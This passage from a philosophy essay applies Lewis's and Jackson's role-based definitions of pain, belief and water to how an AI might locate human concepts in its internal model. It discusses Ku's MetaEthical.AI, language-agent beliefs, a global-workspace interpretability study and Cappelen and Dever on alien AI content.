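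The answer to "Is this creature in pain?" thus depends on the definition:

| | Is it in the state that is pain in humans? | Is it in a state that plays pain's role in this creature? | Is it in the state that plays pain's role in its population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary person, burnt** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Madman, after exercise** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Martian, pinched** | No | Yes | Yes |
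| **Mad Martian, after exercise** | No | No | Yes |

An AI could avoid some of the trouble by giving a longer answer that is true whichever column we prefer. If a doctor asks about the Martian, she probably wants to know whether to treat him and with what. The AI can tell her that he is in a state that does in him what pain does in us, and that a drug that quiets C-fibres won't relieve it. If she asks about the madman, it can say that he is in the state most people would find painful and that he doesn't mind it.

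Lewis's rule implies that whether a man is in pain can depend on who else is alive. Suppose that C-fibre firing plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in a few, and that one of the few is in that state. By Lewis's rule he may be in pain, like the madman. If everyone in the majority then dies, the few become the whole human population, in which the state plays the role of hunger. The man stops being in pain and becomes hungry, although nothing in his body has changed. Many people will feel that this can't be right. If it is, an AI could not tell whether he is in pain from a perfect scan of his brain alone.

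The rule is also hard to apply to software. Suppose an internal state makes every copy of a program avoid damage, and an engineer then retrains one copy so that the same state makes it do sums. The population for that copy might be the copies of the original program, the retrained copy by itself, or every program of the same general design. Lewis could usually rely on biology to determine which groups are natural kinds, but programs aren't divided into species.

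Another critic would object that the list of platitudes leaves out the most important one, that pain hurts. Lewis agreed at the end of the 1980 paper that pain is a feeling, but he concluded that a theory of what makes a state pain is therefore already a theory of how that state feels. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, took up a stronger version of the objection, which he credited to an article Jackson had published the year before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, doesn't know what it is like to taste it, and can't find out by studying any amount of physiology. Physiology therefore seems to leave out some information.

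Lewis replied that the person lacks abilities, such as recognizing the taste, imagining it and predicting whether he would want a second helping. He compared us to a device with two parts. One part stores what people tell it and answers questions by reasoning from that. The other makes a template of each pattern that people show it and uses the template to recognize the pattern later. We have no reason to expect this device to make a template from a description, and if it can't, that isn't because it lacks information.

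An AI that answers questions about pain could be in the same position. It might know everything about a patient's pain, including when it will ease, without being able to imagine it. But if Jackson's argument was right, no list of pain's causes and effects fully describes it. The AI could then find the state that plays the role of pain in an unfamiliar creature and report it truthfully without telling us whether the creature suffers.

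### A decision algorithm for each brain

June Ku's program MetaEthical.AI is meant to search for beliefs and values in this way. Ku wants an AI to pursue what people would value if they reasoned better by their own standards, so the AI has to find their values in a physical description of them. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), she assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

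Lewis had earlier posed nearly the same problem, which was to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and what his words mean, from all the facts about him as a physical system. But in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that this was the right question only if Karl was one of a kind. If Karl is human, we also have to look at other humans, because he might be like the madman. Ku's procedure interprets each brain separately, so it would assign states to a madman by what they do in him.

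Her outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), lists what makes one interpretation of a brain better than another. Each candidate is a decision algorithm, a mathematical description of an agent with degrees of belief and preferences. There must be a function that assigns a state of the algorithm to each state of the brain, and the two must stay in step. If f takes the brain from one state b to the next, g does the same for the algorithm, and I is the function that links them, the requirement is roughly:

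I(f(b)) = g(I(b))

We must get the same result whether we let the brain run for a moment and then translate its state, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. In the vending machine, the division by the latch passes this test. If the latch is off and a nickel goes in, both routes lead to S2. The division by the cabinet light fails because the nickel doesn't change the light.

For a brain, a great many algorithms could pass, so Ku adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour, allowing a much shorter description of how one brain state leads to the next. It should also be charitable, meaning that its degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and its choices should serve its preferences, including its higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. Finally, it should explain as much of the brain as possible. Otherwise, the best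 interpretation of a person might cover just her blink reflex, treating it as a perfectly rational agent that wants only to keep her eyes clean.

The platitudes used here are general ones about rationality. If a woman takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, we would say that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. But she might want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. Both interpretations are coherent, and in both she does what she believes will get her what she wants. The second may need a longer description once we include what she does with towels and raincoats, so compression might rule it out. A critic would prefer to add platitudes about what people usually want, such as not being cold and wet, and about what they usually believe after looking at something. Lewis's common-sense theory contains many such platitudes, which Ku's criteria lack.

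After choosing an algorithm, the AI has to determine what the person's thoughts are about. Ku begins with sensory states, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other contents from them using logical and causal vocabulary. In a later discussion, Ku explains that a thought refers to the outside world if "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains the brain's workings better than "this sensory state" does. If the woman hears a patter, goes to the window and expects to see drops, she is reasoning as though the sound and the sight had a common cause, and her thought refers to whatever that cause is. This is a definition by role, but its only old words are logical, causal and sensory. Lewis deliberately allowed old words of any kind, so his definition of rain could mention clouds and puddles.

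Several readers objected to the assumptions. One doubted that anybody knows how to compute steps such as mapping each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku asked the reader to name a specific function that we don't know how to compute. The only uncomputable one she knew of measures the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. She conceded that the rest might take absurdly long to run. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Another reader compared the project to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that nobody could build, and thought it might be useful in the same way. Ku herself summarized the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". The replies make it plausible that the program defines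 something, but hardly anyone could check whether it defines the right thing, because nobody can run it on a brain and look at the result.

A reader of Ku's later talk objected that brains might be like a thermostat, in which a metal strip opens and closes a switch. We can't tell from the strip whether the thermostat is trying to warm the room or cool it, since that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that putting different things outside a system isn't enough to make it refer to them. The reader then pointed out that a being who could predict every particle in a brain would have no need to explain it in terms of beliefs, and asked for whom beliefs are supposed to be the better explanation. Ku's criteria do give a definite answer, which is the algorithm that scores best. But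 they count short descriptions and charity because people, who need both to understand each other, decided that these matter.

Defining concepts by their role can also go wrong when a person believes in something that doesn't exist. Suppose a man hears a squirrel scratching in his attic and believes that a ghost is making the noise. If his word "ghost" simply means the cause of those sounds, it refers to the squirrel, and an AI that he asks whether the ghost is still there should say yes, which would badly mislead him. One commentator on Ku's project wondered whether it allows for this, since the thing that best fits a person's model may not be what the person wants to refer to. Ku acknowledged that her initial version takes the world's ontology, the list of what exists, as given, either by an oracle or by the AI's world model. In a discussion of consciousness, she also argued that we should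 interpret people as often speaking the truth, even if we have to revise some of what they believe. That policy is reasonable for consciousness, but it gives the wrong answer about the ghost. To avoid this, the AI would need the further platitude that ghosts are dead people, and would need to give it a lot of weight.

### Sentences in a memory stream

The search is much easier if the system keeps its beliefs in English. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, which combine a large language model with software that stores memories, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written backstory that includes its goals. It records its observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. The language model rates these sentences for importance,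 draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence with that content, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that …". One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. All those conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

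They draw on definitions such as Robert Stalnaker's for the roles themselves. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so we need Lewis's technique of finding both at once. The software also gives us a way to tell them apart, because a new observation adds a belief directly to the file, whereas the agent's desires start out in its backstory.

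Stalnaker's definitions concern only what the agent is disposed to do, so they don't require anything in particular to be going on inside it. Lewis's test is stricter, because it requires internal states that cause the behaviour. The sentences look like good candidates for such states, since the software determines how the language model uses them. We could test them as we tested the latch, by deleting the sentence about the party and seeing whether the invitations stop. They might continue, because the agent may also have stored yesterday's plan and its memories of inviting people, or because a language model trained on human writing might decide to hold a party in the middle of February anyway. In that case the sentence is only part of what occupies the role, and the rest is in the other sentences or in the language model, where it is much harder to read.

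Whether a system counts as having beliefs depends almost entirely on the platitude that agents act on their beliefs to satisfy their desires, which is an easy condition to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some of these theories, even a simple program trained by reward would have beliefs. To exclude thermometers, they mention Daniel Dennett's condition that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

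Some philosophers would add that beliefs and desires involve feelings. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent that behaved as a believer would but felt nothing would be a borderline case. On the hedonic theory, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent without experiences would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it, and that we could know visiting aliens had beliefs while still unsure whether they were conscious. An AI could reflect this disagreement by telling us that the Smallville agent wants a party in the sense that explains why it invites others, but that this doesn't settle whether it would enjoy one.

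### A workspace in a language model

The platitudes that define a role can also come from science. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. "Conscious" here means available for report, reasoning and control, and the theory's critics doubt that this is the same as feeling something. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for such a workspace in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

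The researchers list five properties of consciously accessible information. A person can report it, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it step by step, and use it for whatever task comes up, and it is only a small part of what the brain processes. Few people could recite this list, so it is not common knowledge in Lewis's sense, but it specifies a role in the same way. Because the question is about the model's own states, the researchers could apply the list directly to its internal activity.

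They used only the property of being reportable to find their candidate. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its activity at a given word is a long list of numbers, h. For layer ℓ they computed:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This measures how a small change in activity at layer ℓ affects activity at the final layer, at the same word and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The final layer's activity leads almost directly to the words the model produces, so this gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction. Pushing the activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to use the word now or later. Activity belongs to what the paper calls the J-space if a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for it.

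The researchers then tested the J-space by changing it. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model named rugby. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

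We should expect some of this because the researchers defined the directions by their effects on words, so the tests of the other properties are more informative. In one, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Nine" and then "seven" became active in the J-space, although the model wrote only about the painting. In another, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So the J-space affects deliberate answers but not more automatic processing, as the workspace role requires.

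*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects outside comments that Anthropic invited and published with the paper. The first is by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the brain version of the theory. They regard the finding as a landmark, but their list of a workspace's properties is longer than the paper's. In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and loops of activity keep it there. In a language model, activity passes through the layers in one direction for each word, although the model then reads the words it has written. Human working memory usually holds three or four items, whereas the J-space seemed to hold about 25. After seeing a draft of the commentary, the Anthropic team ran further tests and found that these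 amount to about six distinct ideas, and that the J-space settles quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. Dehaene and Naccache also mention that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model reproduces everything in the theory. Whether it has a workspace therefore depends on how many of the theory's properties a workspace must have and which matter most. The same question arises for any definition that needs only most of its platitudes to be true. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, call the results the most significant evidence of it so far from research on the insides of language models. They remain very uncertain whether the model feels anything, because being able to report and use information, known as access, is different from feeling. Dehaene and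 Naccache think this difference will disappear once we understand access well enough. Lewis and Jackson disagreed about Vegemite in much the same way. More measurements of the J-space are unlikely to settle whether access and feeling differ.

We also can't tell from the J-space whether the model is in pain. If the direction for "pain" is active, the model is ready to use the word, perhaps because it is reading about someone else's toothache. The researchers implanted concepts such as "lightning" while the model was reading a question about its own thoughts, and it usually reported the implanted concept. If they implanted "pain", it might well report pain, even though nothing had damaged it and it didn't want anything to stop. By Lewis's platitudes, a state with those causes and effects is at most a belief that one is in pain.

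## Water and Jackson's location problem

Lewis used roles to find a few things at a time, such as the states of a machine or a mind. Jackson wanted to know how everything we talk about fits into a world that physics describes in a handful of basic terms. Water, inflation and shopping centres would not appear by name in a complete record of where every particle is and how it moves. Jackson's location problem is to find these things in the world the record describes, or else to conclude that they don't exist. An AI whose model contains only molecules has the same problem when asked how deep a lake is.

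### The short list and the long list

We could describe the world by listing everything in it, but the list would be endless and would not tell us how any item relates to the others. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson instead defends what he calls serious metaphysics, which tries to give a complete account of the world using a limited number of basic notions. This leaves us with a short list of basic ingredients and a long list of things we ordinarily speak of. If something is only on the long list, we have to show that the basic account already includes it without naming it, or deny that it exists. (We could also add it to the short list, as dualists do with the mind, but that means giving up the claim that the original account was complete.)

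One of Jackson's examples is the spoken sentence "Grass is green", which is both a pattern of sound and true. A physical account gives the air pressure at each moment, but truth is not one of its quantities. So either the sentence's truth is somewhere in the physical facts about the sound, the speaker and the grass, or there are no true sentences.

Jackson's test for whether something has a place is known as entry by entailment. A thing has a place in the basic account if and only if the account entails that it exists. To see what this involves, it helps to think of a statement as narrowing down how things might be. Jackson (2004) compares this to drawing a circle on a map to show where the treasure is. If [P] is the set of possible situations in which the basic account P is true, and [M] is the set in which some other statement M is true, then P entails M when

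[P] ⊆ [M]

In other words, there is no possible situation in which the account is true and the statement is false. The two don't need to share vocabulary. Suppose an account says only that there are points at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). It doesn't contain the word "square", but points in those positions must be the corners of one.

A physicalist has to claim the same of everything on the long list. Jackson says in *From H2O to water* that the physical nature of the world must determine where the shopping centres are and which are the biggest, what people are feeling, and the current rate of inflation. If it doesn't determine the rate of inflation, then either physicalism is false or there is no such thing as inflation.

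An entailment can hold even if nobody can recognize it. Anyone who knows what a square is can find one in the four coordinates, but people knew water for thousands of years before they could have found it in a list of molecules. A machine that answers questions needs an entailment it can follow, because containing the answer isn't enough. Philosophers call a truth a priori if we can know it without relying on evidence from experience. Jackson argues that the step from a full physical account to the facts about water is a priori too.

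### The argument line by line

Jackson, in *Physicalism and the A Priori*, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. H₂O covers 70 percent of the Earth.
2. H₂O is the watery stuff.
3. Water is the watery stuff.
4. Therefore, water covers 70 percent of the Earth.

Something is "watery" if it fills the water role, meaning it has the properties people commonly know water to have, such as falling from the sky, filling the oceans, being liquid at room temperature and being safe to drink.

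The first two lines are ordinary facts that people had to establish by investigating the world. Jackson thinks the third, conceptual line only reflects a decision by English speakers to use "water" for whatever stuff does these things. Chemists' experiments in the late 1700s and early 1800s showed that water is H₂O. If the third line also needed evidence, chemists would still have to test whether the watery stuff is water, which nobody thinks is necessary.

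We can know the third line without evidence, even though it might not have been true. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name for a kind still refers to the same kind when we talk about how things might have been. If some other liquid had filled the oceans and H₂O had existed only as a rare gas, that gas would have been water, and water would not have been the watery stuff. "Water is H₂O", by contrast, could not have been false, but we needed experiments to find it out. The first line of Jackson's argument therefore necessitates the last by itself, since H₂O can't cover most of the Earth without water doing so. But someone who knows only the first line needs the second and third to work out the last.

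Suppose an AI's model tracks the molecules at the Earth's surface and sorts them into numbered kinds, and H₂O happens to be kind 17. Someone asks how much of the Earth water covers. The AI can reason like this:

1. Kind 17 covers 70 percent of the Earth. (The model implies this.)
2. Kind 17 falls from the clouds, fills the oceans, flows at room temperature, and people drink it. (The model implies this, provided we have already linked "cloud", "ocean" and "drink" to parts of it.)
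3. Water is the stuff that does these things. (People supply this.)
4. Therefore, water covers 70 percent of the Earth.

The AI could infer the third line from a model that covered both the molecules in lakes and clouds and how English speakers use the word "water", but not from facts about the molecules alone, however many it had.

Establishing the second line takes a great deal of work, which Chalmers and Jackson divide into two stages. The first goes from particles to large objects, still in the language of physics. It works out how much mass each region contains, which regions move as a unit, what shape they have and how they behave. This is only a change of scale, although the calculation would be enormous. In the second stage, someone who has the concept of an ocean or of water judges whether it applies to what the first stage describes.

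Chalmers and Jackson add two kinds of information to microphysics, besides the "that's-all" statement that excludes angels. One is a "you are here" marker. The universe might contain another inhabited planet, where a liquid with a different formula, XYZ, fills the oceans. With only a perfect map of both planets, we wouldn't know which one we live on, so we wouldn't know whether our word "water" names H₂O or XYZ. An AI therefore has to know which planet its questions come from.

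The other addition is a description of everyone's conscious experiences. We recognize water partly by how it looks and feels, and "hot" and "red" depend even more on experience. If physics doesn't imply what experiences people have, it doesn't fully imply the facts about heat or colour either. Chalmers and Jackson take no side in their paper on whether physics implies what people experience. To answer questions about lakes, an AI could probably use people's reports that water looks clear instead of a description of their experiences.

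### When everyone's description is wrong

Jackson's third line works only if the description in it is correct, and people are often wrong about the things they name. Many people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt really found the proof and that his friend Gödel stole and published it. If "Gödel" means whoever proved incompleteness, then everyone who uses the name has been talking about Schmidt. This seems clearly wrong, because they have been talking about the thief and saying something false about him.

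According to Kripke, the name refers to the thief because of a causal chain. People who knew him called him "Gödel", others learned the name from them, and each later use goes back through this chain to him. On his account, speakers don't need to know anything true about the thief to refer to him.

This is a serious problem for an AI that searches by role. If a student asks where Gödel was born and the AI knows the true story, it will find the person who fits her description of Gödel and tell her where Schmidt was born. It can't avoid the mistake by weighing her platitudes about Gödel against one another, because she may have only one.

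Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words like "water". In a common version, which Jackson retells, Fred lives beside a lake. On Monday he looks out and says, "There is plenty of water out there." While he sleeps, someone moves him to Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ instead of H₂O but everything looks the same. On Tuesday he says the same words. XYZ fits everything Fred would say about water as well as H₂O does. Yet most philosophers judge that what he says on Tuesday is false, because his word "water" refers to H₂O, the stuff he learned it from.

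Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that names may work through causal chains because we use them to collect and pass on information about distant things that we know imperfectly. If a name referred to whoever fit our descriptions, it would refer to somebody else whenever we were badly mistaken, and we could never use it to find out that we had been wrong about its bearer. This is also a good reason for an AI to respect causal history, since people are often mistaken about the things they ask about.

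Jackson replies by putting the causal link into the description. Perhaps Fred uses "water" for the watery stuff he has mostly been acquainted with. The liquid outside his window on Tuesday isn't that stuff, so his sentence is false. This also explains why many philosophers think that his word would come to name XYZ if he stayed on Twin Earth long enough. In the argument about the Earth's surface, the second line becomes "H₂O is the watery stuff we are mostly acquainted with", the third changes to match, and the conclusion still follows. For "Gödel", the description would be something like "the man at the start of the chain through which I got this name".

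Chalmers and Jackson add that Kripke's argument is itself an example of the method it is supposed to refute. Kripke described the Schmidt case, and his readers could tell whom the name would refer to just by thinking about it. On this view, Kripke used what competent speakers already know about how names work to show that the simple description was the wrong one.

Defenders of the causal theory can answer that this confuses what a word means with what gives it that meaning. Centuries of history explain why "dog" means what it does, but a child can understand the word without knowing that history. Causal chains might likewise give words their meanings without being part of what speakers know. Jackson asks where the verdict about Fred would then come from. Fred could have used "water" for any watery stuff, and then his sentence on Tuesday would have been true. Something about how he uses the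 word must make the sentence false, and Jackson thinks that the longer description captures it.

That seems right about Fred, but it creates a problem for the method. Lewis's platitudes were supposed to be common knowledge. Few people who use the name "Gödel" could state a theory of causal chains, and most would need persuading to accept one. If the definition includes the causal chain, that part comes from philosophers' analysis of how people judge cases, so we can no longer write the definition just by recording what everyone says.

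The longer description also requires much more of the AI's model. The model has to include what Fred drank and swam in before Tuesday, as well as molecules and oceans. To answer the student, the AI has to trace the name through her teacher and her textbook to a particular man. If its model covers the proof in detail but not the teaching, it will still choose Schmidt.

### Whose platitudes?

The appeal to what "we" say about water assumes that we share a list of things we say about it. Chalmers and Jackson imagine one person who knows water only as the liquid from taps and another only as the liquid in the sea. Both use the word competently, but their lists may have almost nothing in common. Similarly, the astronomer Le Verrier could have used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife knew only that it was the thing her husband was looking for.

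They solve this by letting the definition vary from person to person. To work out what Madame Le Verrier means by "Neptune", we need to know about her husband's intentions as well as planets. Jackson responds similarly to the objection that if two different liquids were watery, "we" would say there were two kinds of water, as there are two kinds of jade. He asks what entitles the objector to speak for everybody. Some people might say instead that there was no such thing as water. Each person would have their own version of the third line, and each version would support its own argument.

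This makes the argument safe but the definition less useful, because an AI would need a separate definition for each person who asks it a question. Usually this wouldn't matter, because the liquid in the taps and the liquid in the sea are both mostly H₂O, so the two people would get the same answer from different lists. If the liquids were different, however, the AI's answer to what water is would have to depend on who was asking.

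Chalmers and Jackson set aside people who use a word to mean whatever the experts mean by it, because such people raise no special problem for their argument. An AI that answers the public has to deal with them, since most of us use words like "arthritis" this way. A patient who asks whether she has arthritis wants to know whether a doctor would say so, even if she has some false ideas about the disease. To answer her, the AI should look for what doctors use the word to name. This is simpler than working from her platitudes, but the AI needs to recognize that she is deferring to doctors.

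### Does the conceptual line rest on experience?

Ned Block and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued against the third line in a 1999 paper, *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. They agreed that facts about molecules determine the facts about water, but denied that anyone could get from one to the other by reasoning from the meaning of "water" alone.

One of their examples is a woman who has never heard that water consists of molecules. We give her a complete physical theory and a description, in its terms, of H₂O boiling. She can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows the liquid in her kettle is something else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only a "you are here" marker. They argue that if we tell her that the theory describes the stuff around her, and how that stuff behaves and looks, she can deduce that water is boiling.

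Another example is "ghost heat". Suppose that everything in physics is as we believe, but that some nonphysical stuff also does everything heat does. There would then be two kinds of heat, so it would be false that heat is the motion of molecules. The "that's-all" statement rules out ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker point out that we reject ghost heat because the world is simpler without it, and that simplicity is not part of the meaning of "heat". Chalmers and Jackson accept this, but they think that we use simplicity to find out which world we live in, and that once we know this, we can work out what "heat" applies to without using simplicity again.

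Block and Stalnaker's strongest argument is about what we do when the world surprises us. When we discovered that what we call jade is two different substances, we decided that there are two sorts of jade. When doctors discovered that several diseases underlie what they called rheumatism, they came to use the word for the syndrome rather than for any one of the diseases. According to Block and Stalnaker, people could not settle these cases just by knowing the language. People relied on considerations such as simplicity and tried not to change their usage more than necessary. When we judge from the armchair that H₂O would be water in some imagined situation, we may likewise be relying on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from a scientific culture. If so, the third line seems to need no evidence only because we all acquired the evidence long ago.

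Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, sides with Block and Stalnaker. He points out that words like "waterish" make the conceptual line look more obvious than it is. The word stands for a long description in purely physical terms, which we can call Ω. The line then becomes:

If H₂O is the Ω stuff around here, then water is H₂O.

This no longer looks like something we know just by understanding "water". An AI with a model of molecules would encounter the line in this form.

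Chalmers and Jackson answer with a comparison to knowledge. In a case from Edmund Gettier, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's inferred belief is true and justified, but nearly all philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge. The case persuaded them that knowledge is more than justified true belief. They judged the case from its description alone, without a definition of "knowledge". When Chalmers and Jackson wrote, four decades of attempts had not produced a generally accepted definition.

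The comparison allows Chalmers and Jackson to do without definitions. Having the concept of water, they argue, means being able to say what would count as water in a situation, given a full enough description of it. People can have this ability even if no list of platitudes captures it. Most of Block and Stalnaker's argument that nobody can define "water" is then beside the point. (Jackson is more optimistic than Chalmers that we can find satisfactory definitions, particularly if we can tidy up the concept slightly as we go.)

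Chalmers and Jackson also respond to the worry about background beliefs by arguing that a belief we got from experience may help to explain how we got our concept but is never an essential part of the evidence for applying it. Suppose our verdict that H₂O is water depends on such a belief, for instance that the world is fairly simple. A complete description of the world already settles whether it is simple, so someone who had put the belief aside could recover it from the description. Given a complete description of a messy world, we can still say what would count as water there, even though the belief is false in that world and so can't justify our verdict.

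This works against beliefs but less well against habits of reasoning. A preference for simple groupings is neither true nor false, so a messy world doesn't make it false. People with different preferences might read the same description and disagree about whether there are two kinds of jade or none. Chalmers and Jackson would say these people have slightly different concepts. They also concede that our concepts are often indeterminate, and that what "rheumatism" applied to may not have been settled until doctors chose an answer.

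Polger thinks Chalmers and Jackson's whole defence rests on the comparison with Gettier. One reason to doubt the comparison is that the description of Smith uses words such as "believes" and "justification", which are closely related to "knows", whereas a description of water in terms of particles uses no words closely related to "water". Block suggested in correspondence that a priori entailments are plausible only within a family of related words. Chalmers and Jackson reply that entailments within a family are simply the ones short enough to notice, since an entailment from one family to another would usually need a very long description.

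The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a way to solve the location problem without any a priori step. Let S be the sentence of physics, however long, that states the same fact as "water covers most of the Earth". Then "S if and only if water covers most of the Earth" is a necessary truth. We can use it to infer from S that water covers most of the Earth, even if we can know the equivalence only through experience.

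Whether the AI has the third line matters much more than whether that line is a priori. Both sides agree that well-informed people can usually tell from a full description whether it describes water. They disagree about what these people rely on, which affects what we would have to give the AI. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, a speaker's grasp of the word is enough. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the AI also needs our background theories and our sense of which groupings are simple. An AI that had all our platitudes about jade but different standards of simplicity might apply the word only to the more common of the two minerals.

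In either case, it may be better to ask people about cases than ask them for platitudes. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a "virtual world" machine that would make this possible. A supercomputer stores all the physical facts and calculates how they add up to larger objects. A virtual reality device then lets a person experience how any part of that world would look and feel, so she can say whether there is water in it. They introduced the machine only to show that the step from physics to water is possible in principle, but an AI could use a modest version of it. If the AI can't tell whether something in its model is a lake, it could show somebody a picture of how that place would look according to the model.

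The AI would then learn people's concepts and background beliefs without having to separate them. But it couldn't ask about everything, and people's answers become less reliable as the cases become stranger. Chalmers and Jackson accept that some concepts may have no definite application to situations very different from what we take for granted. They also suspect that some concepts, perhaps including time, space and cause, are so basic that we couldn't work out where they apply from any description that avoids them. An AI would need to have those concepts from the start.

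### States that mean something else

All these arguments assume that the AI's model describes things in a way we could in principle understand, and only lacks some of our words. But Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI's states could have contents that no human thought has, and could also get those contents in a way that human words don't get theirs.

To illustrate unfamiliar contents, they imagine that people in some community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches hospital records, weather data, traffic and much else, and identifies a single factor. The AI points to certain patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we couldn't say what sort of thing it was.

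This doesn't by itself defeat Jackson's test. If the AI's description of the factor is true, it may entail that life expectancy will keep falling, just as the four coordinates entail that there is a square. But the designer can't check that the rest of the argument follows, because nobody can write its first line in English.

A more extreme case is an AI that helps run the global economy and whose states represent probability distributions over strategies in certain games. An account of the world can entail something only if it can be true or false, and a distribution over strategies isn't obviously true or false of anything. The AI might be very good at its job and still contain nothing that could serve as the first line.

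Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to communicate with such a system. One is to find a content we already use that does a similar job. "Ouch" doesn't report anything, but we can treat it as meaning "I am in pain" without losing much. Similarly, if the economic AI gives most weight to strategies that pay off when interest rates rise, we could treat it as predicting a rise. But the prediction would be our interpretation, and the AI might favour those strategies only because they are cheap insurance against a rise.

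The other way is to learn the AI's concept ourselves. We could stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes", but this would give us a word without teaching us anything about the feature. To share the concept, we would have to stand in the right relation to the AI, as we do to an expert whose words we borrow. It is unclear what that relation would be, because deferring to an expert may involve respecting what she knows, and the AI may not know anything in the ordinary sense.

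The claim about how states get their contents creates a different problem. If an AI prints "Lucie is high risk", we naturally read the words as English, but Cappelen and Dever argue that this reading needs justification, because whatever makes our words mean what they do may be absent in the machine. For example, a theory on which meaning depends on speakers' intentions would not apply to a system that had none. They suggest that what the language model GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might have depended on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied much of its training text, extracted and stored web pages.

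A search by role relies on assumptions about how states represent things. The inward search for bakeries, for example, assumes that a feature represents bakeries if bakeries cause it and it affects predictions in a suitable way. If the AI's states get their contents in some other way, the search could reject a state that does represent bakeries or accept one that doesn't.

Cappelen and Dever don't think that just anything could give a state its content. They imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are. To explain the mistake, they compare content to a recession. People who barter and have no banks could still have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but all needing haircuts wouldn't count as one, because that has nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, something can count as content only if it plays the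 sort of role that content plays, such as helping to explain and assess what a system does. So to find out what an AI's states mean, they recommend first looking for whatever plays that role in the AI. This is itself a search by role, and it could fail if nothing the AI did was enough like acting or reasoning. They suggest that we could then look for something even more general that we share with the AI, but they admit that this might never end.

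The paper describes itself as exploratory, and it shows only that such an AI is possible. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that language models have at least some states that correspond to our words. But a language model learns from human writing, so we have reason to expect it to divide up the world as we do. We have much less reason to expect this of a system that learns only from measurements of molecules.

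The possibility matters most when we want to give an AI an instruction rather than ask it a question. Cappelen and Dever consider Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If an AI has no concept of harm, we can't give it this rule as it stands. They propose looking for one of the AI's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing, and comparing its role with the role that the difference between good and bad lives plays for us. These checks might find the AI's nearest concept to harm, but that concept could still differ from ours. For example, it might include every injection but exclude leaving someone alone for years.

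## Phlogiston and atoms, where nothing fits the definition exactly

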